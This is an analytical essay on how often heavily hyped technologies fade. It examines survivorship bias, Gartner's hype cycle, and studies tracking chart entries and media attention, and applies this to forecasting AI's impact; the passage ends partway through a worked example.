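# Technologies That Were Hyped as Transformative and Then Faded: What Their Base Rate Says About AI

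## Why failed technologies have to be counted

A technology is hyped if people publicly made large promises about it at the time, whatever happened to it afterwards. Promoters of the internet in the 1990s expected it to remake commerce and much else, and it lived up to most of its promise. Enthusiasts in the 1980s expected expert systems, computer programs built from rules that human specialists had spelled out, to take over a good deal of professional judgement, but the systems mostly fell short. Today's AI is hyped in this sense too, and people disagree about which of the two it will resemble.

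A common argument that AI will be transformative compares it to steam power, electricity and the internet. Each took time to spread but eventually changed how people live and work. AI resembles them, the argument goes, because it has many possible uses, it keeps improving, and other inventions build on it.

The argument's premises and conclusion may all be true. But its three comparison cases are all successes, and people cite them because they succeeded. They don't show how many other technologies attracted similar promises and then came to little, so they are a poor basis for estimating how likely a hyped technology is to succeed.

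A defender of the analogy can fairly reply that it never relied on promises, only on features such as breadth of use. But we would still need to know how many technologies looked just as broad at the same age and turned out narrow. One example is radio-frequency identification (RFID), in which a scanner reads small tags by radio. In The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, Mark Raskino, an analyst at the advisory firm Gartner, recalled that early hype claimed a huge variety of uses for RFID, and that it later found narrower ones, such as tracking products in warehouses and on shop shelves.

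### Two shares that are easy to confuse

Suppose that over some period 200 technologies were hyped and 6 proved transformative, with 4 in both groups. The other 2 transformative technologies arrived without much hype.

| Invented figures | Became transformative | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyped | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Not hyped | 2 | unknown | unknown |

The first column of the table shows that 4 of the 6 transformative technologies, or 67%, were hyped. The first row shows that those same 4 were among 200 hyped technologies, so only 2% of hyped technologies became transformative. Someone deciding whether to believe a new promise of transformation needs the 2%, but a list of famous successes can only provide the first kind of figure.

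A historian who knew everything about the six successes but nothing about the failures could not work out the second share, because it depends on how many technologies were hyped. With 40 hyped technologies instead of 200, it rises to 10%, and with 2,000 it falls to 0.2%. The first share stays at 67% in every case.

Hype can still be a favourable sign when the second share is low, depending on the table's unknown cells. If there were 10,000 technologies that nobody hyped, and 2 of them became transformative, their success rate would be 0.02%, and a hyped technology would be 100 times as likely to succeed. "Most hyped technologies disappoint" and "hype is a favourable sign" can both be true, though people who argue about AI often defend one as if it refuted the other.

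The 2% in the example is a base rate, the share of cases in a defined group that had a given outcome. A forecaster can use it as a starting estimate for a new case. The denominator is the full group of 200 technologies, including both successes and failures. A forecaster who applies the 2% to AI is placing AI in a reference class, the group of past cases to which it seems to belong. The inclusion rule determines which technologies are counted, and ideally someone could have applied it before knowing the outcomes.

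In practice, most of the difficulty is in choosing which technologies to include. Technologies get into histories of the modern economy largely by succeeding, so a list of those that a particular magazine put on its cover in 1985 is much better than one drawn from such histories. Even a rule free of hindsight can still mix promises of very different sizes. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), a guide to the charts on which Gartner tracks new technologies, gives the example of mesh networks, which link wireless devices directly to one another. Linden and Fenn expected these to matter mainly to companies that run wireless networks, and so to generate less excitement, even at their peak, than services for businesses in general. If mesh networks then failed to transform society, they did not fall short of what was expected of them, and counting them as a failed transformation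 would make the base rate too low. Including only technologies with the grandest promises avoids this problem, but it leaves a short list and a lot of argument about which promises were grand.

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that lasted while overlooking the ones that disappeared. It is an easy error to make about technology because survivors such as the electric light are all around us. Few people remember VoxML, an early language for voice-operated services, or analog high-definition television, both of which Linden and Fenn list among technologies that a competitor made obsolete before they reached ordinary use. A sceptic who cites only famous flops, such as airships and 3D television, selects cases by their outcome, as does an enthusiast who cites only steam and electricity. Neither list shows how many technologies were hyped in total, which is needed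 to calculate a base rate.

### Three levels of success

So far "transformative" has gone undefined, and the size of the base rate depends heavily on where the bar sits. Three levels are useful.

The lowest level is lasting use, meaning the technology is still in ordinary use decades later. The telegraph qualifies, although hardly anybody sends a telegram now. The middle level is broad economic effect, where the technology changes the way many industries work, as electricity and computers did. The highest level is society-wide transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Steam power arguably reached this level, since it was central to the Industrial Revolution.

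A technology can easily pass the first level and fail the second. According to Linden and Fenn, expert systems, virtual reality, genetic algorithms (programs that search for solutions by a process modelled on natural selection) and fuzzy logic (a method of reasoning with degrees of truth) had all shrunk to niche applications by 2003. People still used them, but their impact had fallen well short of what the hype implied. Whether expert systems count as a success or a failure therefore depends on which level is meant.

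The success rate can change a lot depending on which level of success is counted. Suppose that "transformative" in the invented example means having a broad economic effect, that 70 of the 200 hyped technologies are still in ordinary use, and that 1 transformed society as a whole. The success rate is then 35% for ordinary use, 2% for broad economic effect and 0.5% for society-wide transformation. An optimist who quotes the 35% and a pessimist who quotes the 0.5% agree on the facts but count different things as success.

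The analogy that opened the argument has a related weakness, because steam, electricity and the internet may not belong at the same level. The internet has had a broad economic effect, but calling it a second Industrial Revolution is a much stronger claim, and whether electricity qualifies is debatable. If AI is "like the internet", it belongs at the middle level, with a broad economic effect. The conclusion that AI will reach the highest level, that of the Industrial Revolution, depends on the comparison with steam and so rests on a single case.

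### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known general account of what happens to hyped technologies is Gartner's hype cycle, a model in which expectations of a technology rise to a peak, collapse and then recover to a plateau of ordinary use. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, which sells technology advice to companies, introduced the model in 1995. The earliest citation in Word Spy's online dictionary entry *hype cycle* is Fenn's report of January 1995, "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". Fenn advised companies to evaluate potentially high-impact technologies early and to wait before adopting those that offer only incremental improvements. The observation that hype comes before maturity was not entirely new, and Linden and Fenn acknowledge Howard Fosdick, among others, for it.

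Gartner describes the model's five phases roughly as follows. At the Innovation Trigger, a possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before any usable product exists. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, the publicity produces some success stories and many failures. In the Trough of Disillusionment, trials fail to deliver, interest wanes and some producers go out of business. On the Slope of Enlightenment, better products appear and more companies work out what the technology is good for. On the Plateau of Productivity, mainstream adoption takes off.

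The 2003 guide gives rough adoption figures for the later phases. At the foot of the slope, a technology has often reached well under 5% of its potential market. By the start of the plateau, about 30% of its target audience has adopted it. That audience can be small, and Linden and Fenn say the height of the plateau depends on whether a technology is widely applicable or serves only a niche. A technology that reaches the plateau is on its way to lasting use, the lowest of the three levels, but its position on the chart doesn't show that it is transformative or belongs at any higher level.

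The shape comes from adding two curves together. Raskino, who wrote a book on the hype cycle with Fenn, explained the construction to The Irish Times. One component is a wave of social excitement, which rises and then dissipates. The other is the spread of actual use, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off in the familiar S shape. Gartner's 2003 account of the second component includes gains in technical performance as well as adoption, so "maturity" is a fair name for it. In symbols, with $H(t)$ for the excitement at time $t$ and $M(t)$ for maturity, the height of the drawn curve is

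$$E(t) = H(t) + M(t).$$

Early on, $M$ is close to zero and the curve simply follows the excitement up and down. Later $H$ has died away and the curve follows maturity upward. The trough is the stretch between them, where the excitement has gone and the useful product has yet to arrive. (Excitement and maturity have no common unit, so this is a way of reading the picture and not something anyone could calculate. Gartner's label for the vertical axis has also shifted, from "visibility" in 2003 to "expectations".)

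If a technology never matures, $M$ stays near zero and the sum is a single hump that rises, falls and stays down. Gartner's standard chart, however, has only one line, which always climbs out of the trough. The book chapter *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* notes that the model began as a warning to companies against adopting too soon, and that, unlike ordinary economic cycles, it has a "resurrection" built in. The warning was sensible, but the recovery half of the curve describes only the technologies that recovered, which is survivorship bias.

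Gartner's analysts know that technologies fail, and they say so more openly in their written explanations than in their drawing of the hype cycle. Linden and Fenn describe "extinct" technologies, which die before the plateau, and "ghost" technologies, which basically work but attract too little demand, such as terminals built only for using the internet. Their "phoenix" technologies cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment, and in 2003 the examples included artificial intelligence. In Gartner's undated talk *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, an analyst agrees that a technology sometimes enters the trough and never comes out. Raskino told The Irish Times that about 40% of the innovations Gartner tracks eventually reach the plateau.

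In the same undated talk, the Gartner analyst placed generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, past the peak and on its way into the trough. Because the picture has no exit, someone who relies on it alone will infer that recovery comes next. But the hump and the full curve look alike up to the trough, with excitement rising and then falling. They differ in $M$, the evidence of growing use and improving performance. A forecaster has to look for that evidence directly, because neither the drawn recovery nor the trough shows whether it exists.

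The number of failures also depends on how long one waits before giving up on a technology, since a cutoff of eight years will produce more failures than a cutoff of thirty. Gartner's own statements on timing vary a good deal. Linden and Fenn allowed five to eight years for a normal passage through the cycle and one or two decades for slow cases. Raskino spoke of 10 to 30 years. Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the abstract of a Chinese-language chart for AI, says that three to five years is often enough and that "some fall off along the way".

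Gartner's charts are useful for counting hyped technologies, whatever the merits of the curve. Gartner has applied the model to many fields over three decades, and Gartner (2026) discusses the latest edition for AI. Its analysts have to choose each chart's entries before they know how those technologies will fare, so an old chart preserves a list of hyped technologies with much of the hindsight removed. The Irish Times reported 90 charts in a single year, and profiles of 1,963 innovations. Still, the charts include only technologies that Gartner thought worth its clients' attention, not everything that attracted a large promise. Analysts can also miss fast successes. Linden and Fenn observe that text messaging and instant messaging spread so quietly that many companies failed to notice how mature they had become.

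## What happened to technologies on Gartner's charts

In their 2003 guide, Linden and Fenn told companies to expect that "most technologies will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. They argued that technologies differ but people stay much the same, so their reactions should repeat. In *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle*, carried by the German edition of the magazine CIO, Fenn advised planners to begin evaluating potentially high-impact technologies while they were still in the Trough of Disillusionment, because most technologies do emerge from it.

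Gartner is more guarded now. It also concedes, on the web page for its *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024), that some innovations fall off along the way, though "some" could mean one in twenty or three in four.

The hype cycle involves three claims: attention usually rises and then crashes, technologies usually recover from the crash, and the passage through the cycle takes the five to eight years that Linden and Fenn called normal. A technology can easily fit one of these claims while contradicting another. Researchers have tested them either by following entries from one year's chart to the next or by measuring attention directly in newspapers and search engines.

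### Following the entries from year to year

*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) follows more than 200 technologies through the annual editions of Gartner's chart for emerging technologies, going back to the first in 1995. The chart covers many fields. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, wrote the retrospective after a quick search found no useful one.

Only a handful of the technologies on Gartner's charts travelled the whole curve. More than 50 appeared in only one year's chart, and about a fifth became obsolete. Gartner's analysts also missed major technologies. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well."

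Technologies on the 1995 chart alone had very different futures. Object-oriented programming, a way of building software from self-contained units, became so common that it no longer draws comment. Emergent computing faded from public awareness. Speech recognition looked almost finished in 1995 but took decades longer to mature. Mullany came to believe that the median technology doesn't follow the hype cycle. In Mullany's view, it seems to because people unconsciously remember old predictions as better than they were and recall the technologies that survived much more easily.

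"A handful" could mean five out of 200, which is 2.5%, or ten, which is 5%. Either share would damage the claim that most technologies go through the pattern. But a technology counts as completing the cycle only if Gartner's analysts spot it early, keep it on the same chart under the same name, and go on listing it until it is routine. The smartphone, for instance, seems to have first appeared in 2006, already on the Slope of Enlightenment, so it could never have counted, whatever its early years were like. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from the way Gartner kept its charts.

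A bias in the other direction may well be larger. Gartner's analysts place each technology by consensus. According to Linden and Fenn, they go mainly by the level of hype in the early phases and give more weight to maturity later on. But they can only place a technology somewhere on the curve. An analyst with a dying technology can put it in the trough or leave it off, and an analyst who believes in the curve will naturally move an entry forward as the years pass. Charts made this way should be full of technologies that follow the hype cycle, which makes it significant that Mullany found so few.

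The Economist extended Mullany's work in August 2024 in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, an article assessing AI's prospects. It used Gartner's placements and its own calculations to estimate that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. It also estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not recover.

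These two estimates have different denominators, and people who quote them often run them together. The fifth is a share of all the technologies traced. The six in ten is a share of only those that reached the trough. Put together, they imply something that the article leaves unstated. Let $T$ be the share of all technologies that fall into the trough. Four in ten of those climb out, and every technology that completes the cycle must be among them, so

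$$0.4\,T \ge 0.2, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad T \ge 0.5.$$

At least half of the technologies fall into the trough, on these figures, and at least three in ten fall in and stay there. Taking the lowest value of $T$, a hundred technologies would divide like this:

| Path | Technologies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Fell into the trough, then reached wide use | 20 |
| Fell into the trough and did not return | 30 |
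| Never fell into the trough | 50 |

These estimates are so rough that "at least half" could really be 40%, so Linden and Fenn's statement that most technologies go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment is borderline. Fenn's statement that most technologies emerge from the trough is wrong if The Economist's estimate is even roughly right.

The third row of the table combines technologies with very different fates. The Economist mentions cloud computing, solar power and social media as technologies that spread without a boom and bust, while others in that row may never have attracted much interest. Raskino put the share of tracked innovations that reach the plateau at about 40%. If 20 in 100 get there by way of the trough, then about 20 more get there without passing through it. This calculation deserves little weight, because it combines a Gartner analyst's remark about the company's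 charts in general with the magazine's estimate from its own data. But it fits The Economist's observation that lots of technology becomes widely used without a boom and bust.

Mullany found that a handful of technologies completed the cycle, while The Economist found that a fifth did, which would be 40 out of 200. The most likely explanation is that The Economist calculated parts of technologies' histories that are missing from the charts, so a technology with a patchy record could still count as having completed the cycle. The article gives neither the number of technologies nor the rule for deciding when one has risen again, so readers can't check this explanation from the text. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told the magazine that it is hard to say much definitively about "vibe-based data".

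The missing rule matters most for the six in ten that did not rise again. Some of them had fallen into the trough only a year or two before The Economist counted, so they had hardly had a chance to recover. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that observation stops before a case's final outcome is known. For example, a count made in 2000 would have put voice over IP (phone calls over the internet) among the technologies that didn't come back. In 2002 Fenn described it as one of the "long-time trough residents" that were finally moving up, as companies put it to real use. The Economist's journalists touched on the problem when they wrote that Web3 (a proposed internet built on blockchains), home 3D printers and carbon nanotubes had gone from euphoria to panic and had not returned, "or at least not yet".

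Six in ten is therefore probably too high an estimate of the share of technologies that never recover, though nobody can say by how much. If 100 technologies had entered the trough and 60 were still there, more than 10 of those 60 would have to emerge for Fenn's claim that most do so to be true. That is possible, especially if many of the 60 had entered recently.

The case for expecting a recovery is stronger when it rests on more than the shape of the curve. The Economist gives the example of railways. Investors in 19th-century Britain poured money into railway shares, and after the bubble burst, the companies still used the capital to build the lines. Similarly, before the crash of 2000 brought down 135 big dotcom companies, telecoms firms had spent billions on fibre-optic cable that later carried the internet's growth. Both booms paid for infrastructure that others could use after the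 original investors had lost their money. A boom that paid mostly for advertising would leave much less behind, so these examples support predicting a recovery mainly for technologies whose booms build lasting infrastructure.

### How fast the entries move

The promise of five to eight years is easier to test than a claim about human nature, because it has numbers in it. Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert tested it in *The hype cycle model* (2016). They took Gartner's charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009, which contained 46 technologies, and worked out how quickly the technologies moved through the five stages. The average was 0.23 stages a year. Dividing the five stages by that speed gives the length of a full cycle:

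$$\frac{5 \text{ stages}}{0.23 \text{ stages per year}} \approx 21.7 \text{ years}.$$

Dedehayir and Steinert give 21.76 years, and the small difference presumably comes from rounding the rate to 0.23 stages a year. A technology would need to cover 0.63 stages a year to finish in eight years, and one stage a year to finish in five. The energy technologies moved at roughly a quarter to a third of the promised pace.

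The estimate is not nearly precise enough to justify two decimal places, since a hundredth of a year is less than four days. Seven annual charts span six years. At 0.23 stages a year, an average technology moves about 1.4 stages in that time, which is far short of the whole cycle. The length of the full cycle is therefore extrapolated from partial progress, and some technologies never complete it.

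Counting whole stages also makes measured speed imprecise. A technology that takes three years to move from the start of the trough almost to its end counts as having moved zero stages, but if it crosses the boundary the next year, it counts as having moved one. Over twenty years such jumps would even out, but over three or four they can easily double a technology's measured speed or reduce it to zero.

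A deeper problem is that an average speed may not match the speed of any technology in the group. Imagine 100 technologies, of which 23 advance one stage every year and 77 never advance. Their average speed is 0.23 stages a year, and the same division gives a cycle of about 22 years. Yet the 23 would finish in five years, as Gartner promised, and the other 77 would never finish. If all 100 instead advanced 0.23 stages a year, the average would be the same, but all of them would eventually finish. The average therefore can't distinguish a group with 77 failures from a group with none, and a base rate depends on that difference.

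Gartner could fairly object to the choice of industry. Besides the normal speed, Linden and Fenn described a "fast-track" class, which takes two to four years, and a "long-fuse" class, which may take two decades. They listed trouble with regulation among the signs of a long fuse, along with reliance on infrastructure that doesn't exist yet, as with fuel cells, which need a distribution network. Much of the energy sector fits that description, and 21.76 years is only slightly over the two-decade limit.

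This reply is weak because the three speeds together cover nearly any result. According to the same guide, fast-track technologies skip the peak and the trough, so a technology that never went through a hype cycle needn't count against the model either. Gartner could make the timetable testable by assigning every technology a speed when it first goes on the chart and checking the assignments later. Without that, a defender of the model can always say afterward that a technology that missed the eight-year limit had a long fuse.

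The 46 technologies had already appeared in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010), which looked at the same sector over the same years. Since Steinert worked on both papers and the data overlap so heavily, the two count as a single test. The earlier paper is still valuable because it compares Gartner's treatment of three of the technologies (tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it) with the number of news articles and search requests they attracted. Steinert and Leifer strongly criticized Gartner's approach and urged the company to adopt an explicit mathematical model so that it could calculate a technology's position from data.

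Their complaint applies to every count in this part of the literature. Without such a model, 0.23 stages a year measures how fast analysts moved a marker on a chart, and the technology may have developed faster or slower. Linden and Fenn acknowledged that a single technology can hold radically different positions on different Gartner charts. In 2003, for example, speech recognition could be on the Slope of Enlightenment for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers.

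One larger study seems at first to contradict these findings. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025) reports that an analysis of 151 emerging technologies demonstrated that most of them pass through all five stages of the hype cycle before achieving widespread acceptance. Truong hypothesises that opinion about generative AI will follow the same course. If this description of the analysis were accurate, it would be the best evidence for the hype cycle, with a sample more than three times the size of Dedehayir and Steinert's.

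*Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, 2020) uses six indices calculated from Gartner's 2008 to 2017 charts to rank the 151 technologies and identify weak signals and outliers. Its main result is a top ten, headed by augmented reality, human augmentation and quantum computing. It reports no test of whether technologies complete the cycle. The ranking clearly doesn't measure that either, because quantum computing came third even though quantum computers were nowhere near mainstream adoption in 2017.

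The data could hardly have supported Truong's reading anyway. Gartner issues a given chart once a year, so a technology must be on at least five charts to appear in all five stages, and must have first appeared by 2013 to do so by 2017. "Most" of 151 technologies means at least 76, and all of them would have had to appear by 2013 and then keep moving through the stages. If a cycle took a steady eight years, even the technologies on the first chart would only just have finished. Kaivo-Oja and colleagues' paper is therefore not evidence for or against the hype cycle, and Truong's citation of it should not count in the cycle's favour.

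### Measuring attention directly

Researchers can look for hype cycles without relying on Gartner's judgement by counting the newspaper articles or web searches about a technology each year and checking for a rise, a fall and a recovery. Dedehayir and Steinert's paper also reviews published studies that did this, which reported 23 patterns. The original researchers claimed a full hype cycle in 9 of the 23. When Dedehayir and Steinert examined the same patterns themselves, they accepted 4.

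The share is 39% by the authors' reading and 17% by the reviewers', a minority either way. If the 23 had been a random sample of technologies, sampling error alone would put the true share behind the stricter figure anywhere from about 7% to 37%. But they weren't a random sample. People who study hype tend to choose technologies they already know were hyped, and to prefer a striking rise and fall because it makes a better paper. Both tendencies should push the share up. The 17% is close to The Economist's fifth, but the two figures come from different kinds of data and different groups of technologies, so the agreement may be luck.

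The counts of 9 and 4 differ because the authors and the reviewers, looking at the same patterns, disagreed about five of the nine. Identifying a full hype cycle in a graph evidently takes judgment, such as how far coverage must fall to count as a trough, and whether regaining a third of the lost ground counts as a recovery. A researcher who decides these questions after looking at the graph will find more hype cycles than one who decides them beforehand.

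A fall in coverage is hard to interpret because journalists lose interest both in technologies that flop and in technologies that everyone has. Linden and Fenn noted that hype typically disappears once a technology is fully mature, when only a few specialist magazines still follow it. Object-oriented programming and emergent computing have both dropped out of the news, but only emergent computing failed. Distinguishing failure from wide adoption would require a measure of use as well as an article count.

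Shi and Herniman (2023) reviewed this literature in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* and found little academic research on the hype cycle, considering how many companies use it. Most of the empirical work tries to confirm that hype cycles exist, using patents, press coverage or search activity as a proxy for expectations, and does little to explain why hype rises and falls. They also point out that most of the hype curve comes before adoption begins. This limits the curve's usefulness to forecasters, who want to predict adoption but have only a record of what people expected.

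Some published results support the hype cycle. Shi and Herniman describe a study of biofuels in the Netherlands, for which Alkemade and Suurs (2012) collected several thousand public statements about the technologies' prospects from 2000 to 2008 and sorted them by their characteristics. Alkemade and Suurs found signs of hype-cycle dynamics in all three of the biofuel technologies they studied. This is better evidence of changing expectations than a count of articles, because it includes what people were promising. But all three biofuels were subject to the same national policies and the same oil price in one small country, so they are closer to one case than to three.

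van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, deliberately chose cases that had little in common. One was internet telephony. Another was gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes. The last was high-temperature superconductivity, the ability of certain materials to carry electricity without resistance at temperatures that are still very cold but much less so than earlier superconductors needed. The circumstances of these fields are very unlike. A company can try out internet calls on a network it already has, while a gene therapy must get through clinical trials before doctors can use it widely.

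van Lente and colleagues concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot". They traced the differences partly to the interplay between expectations at different levels. People can hold hopes for a particular project, for a field as a whole, and for some larger goal that the field is meant to serve. A failed project may leave the field's reputation intact, or it may bring the whole field into doubt, and this affects how well the field copes with disappointment. Three case studies can't supply a rate. They do count against the idea that human psychology imposes a single shape on every technology, which was Linden and Fenn's reason for expecting most technologies to conform.

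Fuel cells are the best-studied example of what happens to a technology's development after expectations collapse. A stationary fuel cell generates electricity on site, for instance in the basement of a house, by a chemical reaction instead of burning fuel. In *What happens after a hype?* (2010), Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard identified a hype around these devices in 2001, followed by clear disappointment. Developers mostly carried on, and innovation activities remained largely unaffected, although the idea of a trough implies that developers give up.

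Ruef and Markard offer two explanations for why work on fuel cells continued after the disappointment. First, the disappointment lowered expectations of fuel cells but left in place the broader ideas that justified the work. Someone who thinks homes will eventually need a cleaner source of power, for example, has a reason to keep funding fuel cells after a bad year. Second, the field had begun to build institutions. Once organisations share such arrangements, each benefits from the others' presence, and continuing is easier than it was for the pioneers.

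In *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012) compared how different kinds of organisations responded to the same episode, and found that some were more sensitive than others to the swings in expectations. Ruef and Markard worked on both papers, and both papers cover one case, so they do not show how often technical work survives a collapse in attention. The case does show that such work can continue for years after public interest falls. A forecaster who sees press coverage of a technology collapse has learned something about journalists and investors, but would still need to check whether engineers have stopped working on it. Continued work does not guarantee success either. A technology that engineers work on for decades, but that never reaches the use its promoters promised, still meets the definition of a faded technology.

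### Do most of them appear briefly and vanish?

Mullany remarked that "an alarming number of technology trends are flashes in the pan", and The Economist quoted him with approval. His remark seems to be the source of the common claim that most technologies on Gartner's charts appear briefly and then vanish, though "an alarming number" does not necessarily mean most.

Mullany counted more than 200 technologies, of which more than 50, or about a quarter, appeared on the chart for only one year. For the summary to be true in that sense, that number would have to exceed 100. Adding the fifth that became obsolete would bring the share to only about 45%, even if the two groups didn't overlap, and an obsolete technology may have spent many years on the chart first.

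Technologies stayed on Gartner's charts for roughly two to four years on average. Nobody has published the full distribution, so this estimate assumes that a typical chart carried 35 technologies. Twenty charts would then have 700 entries, and if 200 technologies shared them, each would have appeared about 3.5 times. Without the 50 that appeared only once, the remaining 150 would have averaged more than four appearances. The same assumption applied to Kaivo-Oja and colleagues' ten charts and 151 technologies gives a lower average of about 2.3 appearances, partly because a ten-year window cuts off the beginnings and ends of many stays. These stays are much shorter than the five to eight years that a normal passage through the cycle was meant to take, so a typical technology left the chart before Gartner could have shown it reaching the end.

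The energy charts show a different kind of failure to progress, in which technologies stayed on the charts but advanced slowly. They moved forward an average of 0.23 stages a year. If they moved one stage at a time, an entry stayed in the same stage in about three years out of four.

"Vanish" is the more doubtful half of the summary. Mullany's single-year figure counts technologies that left the chart after one appearance, and a technology can leave because it failed, because it succeeded, or because Gartner's analysts renamed it. Mullany counted about a fifth of the technologies as obsolete, and The Economist's estimates imply that at least three in ten fell into the trough and had not yet recovered. Both figures are large enough to refute the idea that recovery is normal, but neither amounts to "most".

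## Why leaving the chart does not mean failing

A technology can leave Gartner's charts because it failed, succeeded, got a new name or merged into a larger technology, or because Gartner's analysts dropped it to make room for something newer. In all five cases, its name disappears from one year to the next, so the charts alone don't show why it left.

Out-Law News' *Hyped technologies for 2005* (2005) named about a dozen of the 44 entries on that year's chart for emerging technologies. Podcasting succeeded. Grid computing, which pools the processing power of many machines, largely merged into cloud computing. Desktop search, at first a separate program for finding files on one's own computer, became a standard part of operating systems. These three would no longer belong on a chart of emerging technologies, though none of them failed.

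The Gartner analyst who said in an undated talk that generative AI was heading into the trough also said that Gartner regularly asks whether a technology went away, became obsolete or became part of something else, but the chart doesn't show the answers.

### Clearing space

A technology can leave the chart for purely editorial reasons. The best evidence is from 2019, when Gartner (2019) refocused its emerging-technology chart on technologies that earlier editions had not featured. Gartner retired most of the 2018 entries as a result, but said they had not "ceased to be important."

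Gartner's press releases list the entries for both years. Gartner (2018) named 34 of the 35 technologies on that year's chart. Only nine of those 34, including 5G, biochips and flying autonomous vehicles, were on the 2019 chart, so nearly three-quarters left the chart in a single year. On a generous reading, ten remained, if 2019's "immersive workspaces" is 2018's "smart workspace" under another name.

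Deep neural networks, the many-layered networks behind today's AI, left Gartner's chart in 2019. A year earlier, Gartner had expected them to reach mainstream adoption within two to five years. A researcher who treated leaving the chart as failure would have written them off three years before the release of ChatGPT.

Gartner's analysts have also limited a technology's stay on the chart to three years, again to free up space. But Gartner (2020) expected most of the 30 entries on that year's chart to take more than five years to reach the plateau. Under a three-year limit, most of those technologies would leave the chart before reaching the plateau, even if all of them eventually succeeded.

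Gartner's new policy therefore partly explains short stays on the chart after 2019. It didn't affect Mullany's count, which ended in 2016, but the chart had also shrunk before the policy. The 2005 chart had 44 entries, and Insurance-Canada.ca's *Gartner Highlights 27 Technologies in the 2008 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies* (2008) gives 27 for 2008. At least 17 of the 2005 entries therefore had to leave within three years, however well they were doing. Gartner's other charts change in the same way. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's Hype Cycle for AI, 2020* (2020) counted 13 entries that Gartner had removed, reclassified or moved to other charts since the previous year's edition.

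### Too ordinary to list

Some successful technologies dropped off Gartner's energy and utility charts. In Dedehayir and Steinert's table of the 46 technologies on those charts, about 15 disappear between 2004 and 2005. They include enterprise resource planning (software that handles a company's accounts, stock and orders in one system), customer relationship management (software for keeping track of customers) and call centres. All three are in ordinary use today.

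Those 15 are about a third of the technologies that appeared in seven years of charts, and they left together. Technologies seldom fail on the same date, so it is more likely that the analysts decided general business tools no longer belonged on a chart about energy. That is only an inference from the timing and from what was dropped. The removal of customer relationship management in 2005 did not mean it had failed. Raskino told The Irish Times that it spent about 20 years in the hype cycle before it became a norm in business.

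Big data, the analysis of data sets too large for older software to handle, is harder to classify. *Self-Driving Cars Compete With The IoT* (Press, 2015) recounted that it was at the peak in 2013, lost that place to the Internet of Things in 2014 and was off the chart in 2015. In BigDATAwire's *Why Gartner Dropped Big Data Off the Hype Curve* (2015), Betsy Burton, who wrote Gartner's 2015 report, said big data was dropped because it had become "prevalent in our lives" and was no longer an emerging technology.

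That sounds like success, although a year earlier Gartner had put big data five to ten years from the plateau. Either big data matured very quickly or Burton used a different test from the one behind that forecast. Burton also said that big data had become part of many other hype cycles, which sounds more like a merger. The chart also shrank that year from 44 entries to 37, so there was less room. Failure is the only one of the five explanations that clearly doesn't fit this departure, and three of the others do.

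### New names for old work

Big data was partly a new name for older work. In the 1990s, companies that searched their sales records for patterns called the work data mining. Much of the same work was called analytics in the 2000s and big data in the 2010s. The data sets grew and the methods improved, so more than the name changed. Still, counting each name as a separate technology gives three that came and went, a success rate of 0 out of 3, while counting the underlying activity gives one that has lasted about thirty years, or 1 out of 1.

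The pattern continued in 2015. Data science and prescriptive analytics left the chart along with big data, BigDATAwire noted, while "citizen data science" and "advanced analytics with self-service delivery" joined it.

A new name can also hide a recovery. CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* puts tablet computers at the bottom of the curve in 2005. In 2010 Fenn listed "media tablets (such as the iPad)" among the technologies at the peak, in a statement carried by Hypergrid Business' *Gartner’s 2010 Hype Cycle Special Report Evaluates Maturity of 1,800 Technologies*. These are two entries by name, but they could equally be one technology that left the trough once somebody built a good version.

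Following a technology through its changes of name can also mislead, because nearly every failed technology is related to one that succeeded. An airship enthusiast could point to the aeroplane and say that air travel succeeded in the end. Researchers who trace such connections without limit can turn most failures into successes, so they need to decide what counts as the same technology before looking up what became of it.

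### Technologies that came back

Some technologies are doing badly when they leave the chart but recover later. This is the censoring problem again, and it is worse for counts based on the charts because an entry's record stops when Gartner drops it.

Virtual reality, for example, had shrunk to a niche by 2003, according to Linden and Fenn. *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) reported that it was heading towards mainstream adoption on Gartner's chart by 2016. Shops now sell headsets to ordinary consumers, though mostly for games, so the technology returned without fulfilling its original promise. Speech recognition looked almost finished in 1995, was still on the emerging-technology chart in 2005, and became routine only when people began talking to their phones. Linden and Fenn expected mesh networks to interest mainly network operators, but many homes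 eventually got them as sets of Wi-Fi routers that relay one another's signals.

Mobile commerce came back more strongly than any of these. The phones of 2001 were too limited for shopping, and a count made in 2005 would have recorded the idea as a failure. It took off only with the smartphone. *The Most Hyped Technology of Every Year From 2000-2018* (Routley, 2019) reports that by 2019 people made nearly half of all online transactions on mobile devices.

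Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose that 40% of technologies eventually succeed, and that the successes take anywhere from 10 to 30 years, the range Raskino gave for a hype cycle, spread evenly. The share that has visibly succeeded after $t$ years is then

$$S(t) = 0.4 \times \frac{t - 10}{20} \qquad \text{for } 10 \le t \le 30.$$

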